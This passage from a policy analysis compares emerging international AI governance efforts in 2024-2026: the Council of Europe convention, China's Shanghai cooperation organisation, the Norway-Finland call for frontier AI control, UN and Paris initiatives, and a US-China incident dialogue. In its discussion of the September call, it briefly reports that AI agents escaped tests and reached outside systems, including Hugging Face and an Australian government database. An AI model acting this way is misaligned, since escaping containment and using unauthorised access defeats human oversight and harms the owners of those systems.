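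Scholefield and colleagues thought the public and policymakers might respond only after AI had caused concrete harm, so they wanted companies to report incidents and citizens to be able to report them too. Records of smaller accidents could build support for a treaty before a larger accident happens. This is plausible, but it assumes that smaller accidents will come first and that governments will see them as warnings about more capable models. Governments could also respond by regulating AI at home.

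Under Belfield's proposal, a country that imports advanced chips might accept inspections to keep its supply, even if it doubted that AI was especially dangerous. Countries with strict rules would also have a reason to stop others from attracting companies with looser ones. These incentives are weakest for the United States, which designs many of the chips and already decides who may buy them. Curl asked why such a country would defer to an international agency when it and a few allies can set the rules themselves. Belfield's best answer is that the agency could assure the United States that other countries were not secretly training dangerous models. That might persuade a government worried about such models, but it would be a weak reason to let inspectors into American data centres.

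Finke thought governments would be more willing to join an agreement if they could see a way to leave it. But that can only help once they want a limit, and Finke simply assumed that they feared AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. As a first step, Finke suggested asking American and Chinese experts which risks worried them and which safety methods they found most promising. The survey would probably reveal many disagreements, but it could also find some points of agreement between the two countries' experts, and it could start before either government agreed to negotiate.

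## Two AI treaties already signed: the Council of Europe convention and the Shanghai organisation

Governments have already signed two treaties on AI, but neither would limit the size of training runs or provide for inspections of data centres. The first comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of forty-six states that is separate from the European Union. It took five years from the start of a feasibility study to signature. The second establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China proposed the organisation in July 2025, and twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement less than a year later.

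### Five years from study to signature

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, on which every member state has a seat, set up an ad hoc committee on AI to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. In its feasibility study, finished in December 2020, the ad hoc committee concluded that existing human rights treaties applied to AI but left gaps, for example on transparency and human oversight. It compared updating those treaties, writing a new one and issuing non-binding guidance, and suggested combining binding and non-binding texts. A year later it delivered a list of possible elements for a treaty.

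The ministers gave a negotiating mandate only then, to a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in April 2022 and finished its text in March 2024. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

States followed a similar order for the high-seas treaty, working on its elements before they told anyone to write articles. The governments that commissioned the study could also turn it into a negotiation, and they could have stopped after the study without losing much. The committee that drafted a criminal court statute in 1951 had no such stopping point.

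Starting with a study also fixed the convention's subject early. The study came out almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, when governments were mostly worried about courts, police forces, welfare offices and employers using software to make decisions about people. The convention defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That definition covers both frontier models and programs that sort job applications. The convention has no separate category for the most capable models and no computing threshold.

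### Concessions to governments outside Europe

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe joined the negotiations: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. The European Union took part too. China did not, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, a few weeks before the negotiating committee first met.

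American participation mattered most, and it had a price. According to press reports in January 2023, the committee moved the drafting into a group open only to governments that might join, at the request of the United States, which did not want to show its negotiating position to campaign groups. The Americans also wanted the treaty's duties to apply to public bodies, leaving each government to decide what to ask of private companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered. The final text treats different users of AI differently:

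| Activity | What a party to the convention must do |
|---|---|
| Use by a public authority, or by a company acting for one | Apply the convention |
| Use by other private companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and duties or by taking "other appropriate measures" |
| Protection of national security | No duty to apply the convention, on the understanding that the activity respects international law and democratic institutions |
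| National defence | Nothing, because the subject is outside the convention |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Generally nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

If a tax office uses an AI system to select people for fraud checks, the government must ensure the system is transparent enough for those people to challenge the result. If a bank uses a similar system to refuse loans, the government must still address the risks but can choose how. Each party to the convention explains its choice in a declaration and may change it later. Two parties could therefore regulate the same bank quite differently and both comply.

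For frontier AI, when the convention applies (the last row of the table) matters at least as much as how it treats companies. Most of the researchers' draft treaties would apply before or during training, on the assumption that a dangerous model may do harm before anyone puts it on sale. The convention mostly applies once a system is available for use. A developer could train a very capable model and test it internally, and the convention would cover that work only if the testing itself threatened the interests the convention protects.

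Many civil society groups criticised the compromise, having asked negotiators not to give companies and security agencies such leeway. Their complaint is fair if the convention was meant to set a common standard of protection. A defender could answer that without the United States, the treaty would not have covered the companies that make the systems, and that it still obliges every party to address the risks from private actors in some way.

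The United States signed on the first day, along with Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain and the European Union. But the administration that signed left office four months later. The United States won concessions in the negotiations over the trade charter and the criminal court, and still stayed out of both. The concessions it won in this convention will remain in the text whether or not it ratifies, and they apply to every other party.

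### What the parties can do together

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This threshold is close to those of the small technical treaties and far below the sixty ratifications that the Rome Statute needed. Because it is so low and no particular state has to ratify, the convention can enter into force without any country that has a leading AI developer.

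The parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, where they can discuss problems in applying the convention, recommend how to interpret it, exchange information about new technology, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. Each government reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference cannot fine anyone and has no inspectors, so if a government left an awkward case out of its report, the other parties would have to learn of it from journalists, courts or campaigners.

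It can propose amendments, but the Committee of Ministers must adopt them and every party must then accept them. A non-European party has no seat on the Committee of Ministers, but it can block an amendment by refusing to accept it. As under other framework conventions, the parties could add a stricter protocol, which could in principle cover frontier models, but the convention sets no date for starting work on one. People have since proposed a framework convention at the UN too.

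The Council of Europe has begun to set voluntary standards. In November 2024 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA, a method that governments and companies can use to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to that party. This requirement covers uses, such as certain kinds of surveillance, rather than the capability of a model.

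### From a Chinese proposal to 29 signatures

WAICO began with a proposal from its sponsor, China's government, rather than with a study. China made the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies that November. The Russian news agency Интерфакс reported in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* that Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026. On 17 June 2026, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) repeated a Chinese invitation for all parties to join.

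Governments said little in public about the talks. No country had formally announced before the signing that it would be a member, according to *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One of the few public views of the preparations comes from Kazakhstan, whose AI ministry posted a draft on a government website for public comment until 15 July. Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported that the ministry expected no negative social, economic or legal consequences from joining. Kazakhstan and twenty-eight other governments signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, one day after the consultation closed, so comments sent in the last days are very unlikely to have changed the text.

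Shortly before the signing, the Kazakh national news agency Kazinform reported in *Казахстан планирует подписать соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the initiative brought together up to fifty participating states. If that figure was right, many governments took part in the preparations but did not sign on the day.

*Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), from another Russian agency, РИА Новости, lists the first twenty-nine signatories. Eight more signed two weeks later, on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

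| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
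| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The Kazakh outlet Profit.kz also listed Egypt and Qatar among the first signatories, in *Казахстан стал одним из учредителей Всемирной организации по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. The Russian list omits both countries and fits the regional totals that Reuters gave. By November China counted thirty-eight founding members, one more than the table shows.

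None of the thirty-seven states in the table belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India is also absent, as are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which Belfield's plan for controlling advanced chips depended on. China is the only state in the table with companies near the front of AI development, although Russia says it has its own large language models.

### What the Shanghai agreement provides

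According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The Kazakh draft limited the organisation's work to civilian purposes. China's government is also the treaty's depositary, as the Russian business site Клерк.ру noted in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

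Six of WAICO's founding members belong to RCC, a regional communications body. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions for WAICO: aligning technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. WAICO will also help members share experience, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training.

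So the organisation does have a role in technical standards, which might settle how one country's system exchanges data with another's or how a supplier documents a product. Such standards can be commercially important, because a country that builds its hospitals and factories around one set will find it costly to switch. They differ from a safety standard that specifies when a developer must stop training. The organisation's published functions include no inspections, no tests of frontier models and no duty on developers to report what they are building.

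Russia's foreign ministry has published the agreement, but the summaries from governments and news agencies concentrate on its aims. They do not explain how members will vote, which organs will take decisions, how much each member will pay or how many ratifications the agreement needs. Delegates founding the International Atomic Energy Agency argued hardest over such questions, because the answers determined who would run it. An organisation with equal votes and shared costs would differ greatly from one funded by a single government, even if both had the same functions.

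Ratification has started quickly. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026 (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, printed in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify, that the organisation was still being set up, and that China would push to get it running (*外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, from the business news service 第一财经, 2026).

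Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month in a decree signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin. The government told the foreign ministry to notify China, the broadcaster Вести.ru reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

Ratification is the most demanding step a state can take to show commitment, but ratifying the Shanghai treaty required rather little of China, which wrote the proposal, hosts the headquarters and has accepted no published limit on its own developers. Its offer of a headquarters and its promises of money are better evidence of how much it wants the organisation. The first real test of the other founding members' commitment will be whether they send staff and contributions.

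### A seat for developing countries

Xi presented the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South, a term for the world's poorer and middle-income countries. António Guterres, who attended the opening of the Shanghai conference the day after the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. According to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, he said that AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), published in 经济日报, a Chinese government newspaper, argued more bluntly that technology is advancing rapidly, governance is fragmented, and developing countries are badly under-represented in it.

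The Council of Europe's negotiations support this. Eleven non-member states took part, none of them African, and the only Asian ones were Israel and Japan. By contrast, ten African states signed the Shanghai organisation's treaty on the first day.

Members also expect practical benefits. Xi said China would fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres for developing countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. For a government with few AI researchers and little computing power, this help may matter more than any rule about frontier models. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, gave another reason to join, saying that countries now compete for a part in writing the international rules as well as for talent, computing power and data. Dmitry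 Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, hoped membership would help Russian products sell abroad.

Developing countries could already take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which weakens the case for WAICO. Its supporters therefore need to show that it offers something the UN does not. It could offer money and training, since the UN told its own new bodies to manage largely on existing resources.

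Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, made a more ambitious case in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), which considered what kind of organisation China's 2025 proposal should produce. He argued that national rules leave gaps and called for a treaty body with binding safety standards and the means to monitor compliance. It would start as a framework convention and add protocols as members came to agree, because he had seen in the nuclear agency's history how easily members with different interests reach deadlock.

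Huang borrowed a milder tool from civil aviation. Under its treaty, a country that departs from an international standard has to notify the aviation agency. Nobody punishes the country, but the others can see what it is doing, and Huang credited this openness for countries' habit of complying. He also proposed a facility to evaluate frontier models, a shared pool of computing power and a fund for technology transfer, paid for by the advanced members.

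Huang's post appeared eight days after the signing, and what it describes differs greatly from the agreement's published functions. The agreement's stated aims include sharing technology, and it provides for a weak form of standards coordination, but the published functions do not include binding safety rules, monitoring or the evaluation facility. Huang's argument that equal votes in a plenary would give poorer countries real influence also depends on voting rules that the official summaries leave out. Readers who find his case convincing have a reason to want a stronger treaty, but not necessarily to support this one.

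### One sponsor and rival blocs

Western sceptics tend to see the founding of WAICO as a show, according to *Waico*, an article in Singapore's *Business Times* that called the organisation a Chinese AI "club". The article noted the absence of the G7 and the European Union. It also pointed out that Xi had used the Shanghai conference to warn against stretching the idea of national security too far, an obvious reply to American technology policy. On this view, the organisation is as much part of a contest with the United States as an attempt to govern AI.

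The newspaper still argued that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI, even without formal authority. That seems right if members adopt Chinese models, training and technical standards together. It also makes dependence on one sponsor a more serious worry than the organisation being only for show. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, is the depositary of its treaty, ratified first and has promised much of the help that makes membership attractive. A member that relied on this help might hesitate to criticise a Chinese developer after an accident.

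The United States also dominated the first drafting of the nuclear agency's statute, but a conference of eighty-two states later changed the text. If WAICO's other founding members changed China's text, they did so privately. This complicates the argument about a seat at the table, because the countries that most wanted influence over the rules seem to have had no public role before the signing ceremony.

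The list of signatories gives some support to the fear of rival blocs, but several states have ties to both sides. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and the Shanghai agreement in 2026. Serbia, a member of the Council of Europe, also signed in Shanghai. Madiyev, who signed for Kazakhstan in Shanghai, also signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington. This joint statement favours light regulation, support for start-ups and cooperation on economic security (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*). Smaller states can evidently take what each side offers, at least while neither side asks them to choose. Conflicting binding standards would make this much harder.

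The division is sharpest between the United States and China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention, which China had no part in writing, but has not signed the Shanghai agreement, which China has ratified. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI, they set up a dialogue outside both treaties.

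## What governments asked for in late 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text of the call was more cautious. More than thirty governments eventually signed it, and other declarations and meetings followed through November, but none of them included a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

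### Three requests

The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, makes a separate request of each of three groups:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
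- **UN members** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

A government that signed could take part in a study, conclude that the world needed no new institution, and still have kept its word. The General Assembly made a similarly open request in 1948, when it asked jurists whether an international criminal court was desirable and possible.

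Some press reports made the call sound stronger than it was. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) described it as a demand for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the call's text. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the signatories did not create an agency, set any thresholds or establish a testing regime. They also asked companies for mandatory testing without asking governments to pass the laws that would make it mandatory.

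The signatories described incidents without naming them, but the descriptions resemble incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its models had reached outside systems during evaluations.

Some campaigners thought the call was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already had and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license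 AI developers and bar from its market any that failed basic safety requirements (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

Spielkamp is probably right about the time needed. The Council of Europe's convention took five years to reach signature, and it asks much less of developers than an inspection agency would. But enforcing national law does less for countries like Kenya or Iceland, which have no leading developers to prosecute and only small markets to close. It also doesn't prevent governments from exploring an institution. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, had recommended doing both. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reported that she told governments to act on child safety without waiting for a structure that all 193 UN members could accept.

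### Who signed and who stayed out

Some reports counted twenty-one or twenty-two countries among the first signatories. The list has twenty-two names, but two of them are Finnish and one is the President of the European Commission, which leaves twenty countries:

| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
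| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |

By 20 November thirty-two states and the Commission had signed the call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed the treaty for China's organisation in Shanghai two months earlier, so the two groups of signatories overlapped. The Netherlands, which any agency tracking advanced chips would need, also signed the call.

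The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Without the United States and China, the list of signatories covered few of the companies whose models had caused the alarm.

### The American, Chinese and British positions

As chair of the Security Council that month, France called a meeting on frontier AI for 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that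 an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The United States opposed any global regulator. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he prefers to call superintelligence. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Council that a "prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not become global governance, and he told other governments to make laws for their own people.

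American diplomats had taken a similar position in February. When they asked for a vote on the members of the UN panel on AI, they called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

This leaves much less room for bargaining than at the Rome conference in 1998, when the Americans objected to particular rules of the criminal court and other delegations could at least offer to change them. A later administration might think differently, as President Clinton's did about the biological weapons protocol, but governments that want an AI regulator cannot plan on that.

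China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He hoped countries would soon form a broadly agreed framework, and he invited more countries to join the Shanghai organisation, Xinhua reported. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted technology companies to accept regulation by law and oversight by the public.

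Fu's statement is better evidence that China would join talks at the UN than that it would accept verification. Fu's position sounds much closer than the American one to what Norway and Finland wanted, but a country can support the UN as the main channel, and a broadly agreed framework, without letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. China also already has an organisation of its own design, which has published no plans for inspections.

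Britain supported international rules without backing a new institution. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, did not sign in September but said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In November his government offered the expertise of its AI Security Institute and said it wanted to advance international standards, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). It presented this work alongside AI's benefits, such as better treatment for cancer and dementia.

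One clear advantage of the G20 for Burnham's plan is that the United States and China are both members. A G20 agreement could set common standards, but another body would have to check compliance.

### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also addressed the Council on 23 September, as did Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests.

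Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also asked for a fast and accurate system for reporting incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. He told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

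Amodei made three proposals. Countries could begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They could build systems that let governments assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. They could also agree on standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying each other of serious incidents.

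Amodei's second proposal would need people to do the checking, with access to developers in other countries. He was asking for much of an inspection agency's work, though Xinhua's summary does not mention a new institution to do it. National institutes could do some of this work if they trusted each other's results, but they would struggle to check a government that hid a project from them.

Delangue, whose company the OpenAI agents had attacked, asked for more openness. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did, so that others could learn from an attack. He also wanted wider use of open-source tools, because he thought the greatest danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or countries. He criticised frightening, science-fiction language about AI, while Bengio warned the same meeting about catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

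All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents, as did the signatories of the September call. Reporting is easier to agree on than a limit on training because it doesn't stop anyone from building a model. It still requires a common definition of an incident, which Bengio asked for, and some way of finding out when a company hasn't reported one.

The companies' requests are useful evidence that leading developers would accept common tests, but weaker evidence that they would accept an inspector's decision to delay a product. Developers also have a commercial reason to want common standards, since preparing for one set of tests costs less than preparing for dozens.

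### Singapore suggests a treaty

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". This went further than the call his prime minister had signed that week.

Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stood to make. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine. It also needs traffic lights that drivers everywhere understand. He said the world might also need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency do in their fields.

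The ITU writes technical standards, while the nuclear agency also sends inspectors. A country could accept standards for identifying AI agents but refuse inspections of its data centres. Biometric Update reports that the ITU launched a group on identity and trust for such agents in July, backed by fifty-four governments. That is well over the number that had signed the September call by late November, although governments were supporting different things in each case.

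Balakrishnan acknowledged that countries did not trust each other enough for a quick agreement. He proposed starting with scientific cooperation, so that countries could compare test results and report incidents across borders. President Erdoğan of Türkiye also asked for a common legal framework for AI in his speech to the Assembly.

Parliamentarians for Global Action, a cross-party network of legislators, turned Singapore's suggestion into a declaration urging the General Assembly to pass a resolution mandating negotiations. By 23 November, fifty-eight legislators from thirty-six countries had signed it. The signatories may be able to press their own governments to sponsor such a resolution, but they have no vote in the Assembly.

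### Arrangements the United States preferred

While rejecting a global regulator, the Trump administration was also negotiating with China. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents with implications for national security, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Axios reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Center on International Cooperation called the result a narrow deal on AI incidents.

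The agreement did not create an institution or start work on a treaty, but it involved the two countries that an agency for frontier AI would most need. A notification system could also be difficult for them, because a government would sometimes have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure. It is uncertain whether either would do so, and outsiders may never find out.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures resemble the independent evaluation that the September signatories had asked companies for, but the accord has no legal force and gives no role to other governments. If the auditors are strict, the accord could improve safety in the country with the most important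 developers, and it would also strengthen the American argument that a new institution is unnecessary.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants, in Paris and by video. They included the US Treasury Secretary, executives from seven companies, and leaders from eight other countries, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

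The September call asked companies to do things, whereas in Paris companies made promises alongside governments. Each group took on different work:

| Who | What they promised in Paris |
|---|---|
| Developers | Publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks; help qualified outsiders evaluate the models; have a way to interrupt a model's operation; strengthen internal oversight |
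| Governments | Open secure channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |
| Both | Build a common framework for evaluating risks; publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection; improve early warnings and incident reports |

The evaluations would focus particularly on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The signatories planned to use the existing network of national AI institutes for this work. They also agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Like the phrase "explore creating" in September, this postpones the decision on whether to create an institution.

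The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility may have made countries more willing to support the text, but it would make the shared test results harder to compare.

By 20 November seventeen states and ten developers had endorsed the Paris Call. Three days later Macron put the totals at eighteen country leaders and eleven AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a country's market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Oscar Pearce had made a similar proposal. To impose this condition, each government would have to pass or apply a law, and companies could challenge vague principles in court.

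### A framework that is not a treaty

In his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, António Guterres asked leaders to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight". On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN organised with Barbados, he called on UN members to begin discussing the framework. He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

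Guterres's framework is separate from Singapore's framework convention, though the two are easy to confuse. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for technology, said of Guterres's framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use it to build national AI safety systems. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, and support for countries that lack the means to apply them.

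Governments can agree on guidance like this much faster than on a treaty. However, Guterres also wants independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and without a treaty the evaluators would have the same trouble as the UN panel in getting evidence from developers.

The need for help is easier to see. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states had little influence over rules that affected them. She wanted any purchase of a frontier developer's models to include the right to cut them off in an emergency, and thought a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Barbados could put the first demand in a contract, although a small buyer may find it hard to insist on that term.

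The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, although the organisers had not planned a negotiated text. It urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, but sending them would not have committed either government to Guterres's framework.

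Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to carry the request forward. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, meant to build support for the second Global Dialogue, but an informal meeting cannot adopt a resolution. The Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres set for the framework. Representatives from 170 countries attended the first Dialogue, and Guterres said 111 of those countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

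### Where these acts stand on the ladder

Many more leaders now talk about AI at the UN, but the number of speeches that mention it doesn't measure support for an agency. Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. An earlier UN count found the subject in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years before. The speeches included Trump's attack on global control and a warning from South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that AI's benefits might be shared unequally, but neither leader asked for an agency.

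The table ranks the main acts by what they cost the governments involved, with the cheapest first.

| Act | Who acted | What it cost them | Step on the ladder | Negotiating mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising AI at the UN, September | 135 leaders | A few minutes of a speech | Speech | No |
| Framework convention suggested, 26 September | Singapore | Some embarrassment if it drops the idea | Speech | No |
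| Security Council meeting, 23 September | France, which called it, and the other Council members | Preparation, and a place on a crowded agenda | Speech | No |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Barbados and the UN | The work of hosting; very little for those who attended | Speech, with a call to action | No |
| Call for Control, from 21 September | Twenty states at first, later thirty-two, and the European Commission | A shared public position | Joint statement | No, only a request to explore |
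| Paris Call, from 9 November | Seventeen states at first count, later eighteen | A shared position, and promises on whistleblowers and liability | Joint statement | No, only a mechanism to study |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | The United States and China | Officials' time, and possibly the disclosure of failures to a rival | Close to a joint statement | No, a mandate to talk but not to write a treaty |
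| White House accord, 29 September | The United States and six companies | No commitment to other governments | Not on the ladder | No |

The informal meeting in December and the Dialogue in May will both start on the lowest step, though governments could use either to find sponsors for a resolution. Sponsoring a resolution would be the next step up, and a vote on it would show how many governments opposed the idea.

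None of the acts in the table included an offer of money or a headquarters for an agency with verification powers. Lee promised a global AI hub in South Korea that would bring together international organisations and development banks, but its purpose is to apply AI to problems such as climate change and food security. China had already gone much further, but for its own organisation in Shanghai.

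The table probably understates the importance of the US–China dialogue. Thirty-two governments could sign the September call without changing anything in their own laboratories, and most have no frontier laboratories. The United States and China have agreed only to talk, but if either reported a serious accident to the other, that would be a greater sacrifice than any signature in the table.

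## Should states show interest before a treaty is drafted?

By November 2026 researchers had drafted several treaties for frontier AI, but governments had not told anyone to negotiate one. Whether this is the wrong order depends partly on how earlier institutions began. The table compares ten of them, leaving out bodies that states created by resolution, such as the UN panel on AI, because they have no founding treaty. A "full text" is a complete set of articles, whoever wrote it. A state is "indispensable" if the institution could not do its intended job without that state, whatever the treaty's formal conditions.

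| Institution | First official proposal | First full text | Adopted or signed (time since proposal) | In force (time since adoption) | Interest when drafting began | Were the indispensable states interested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
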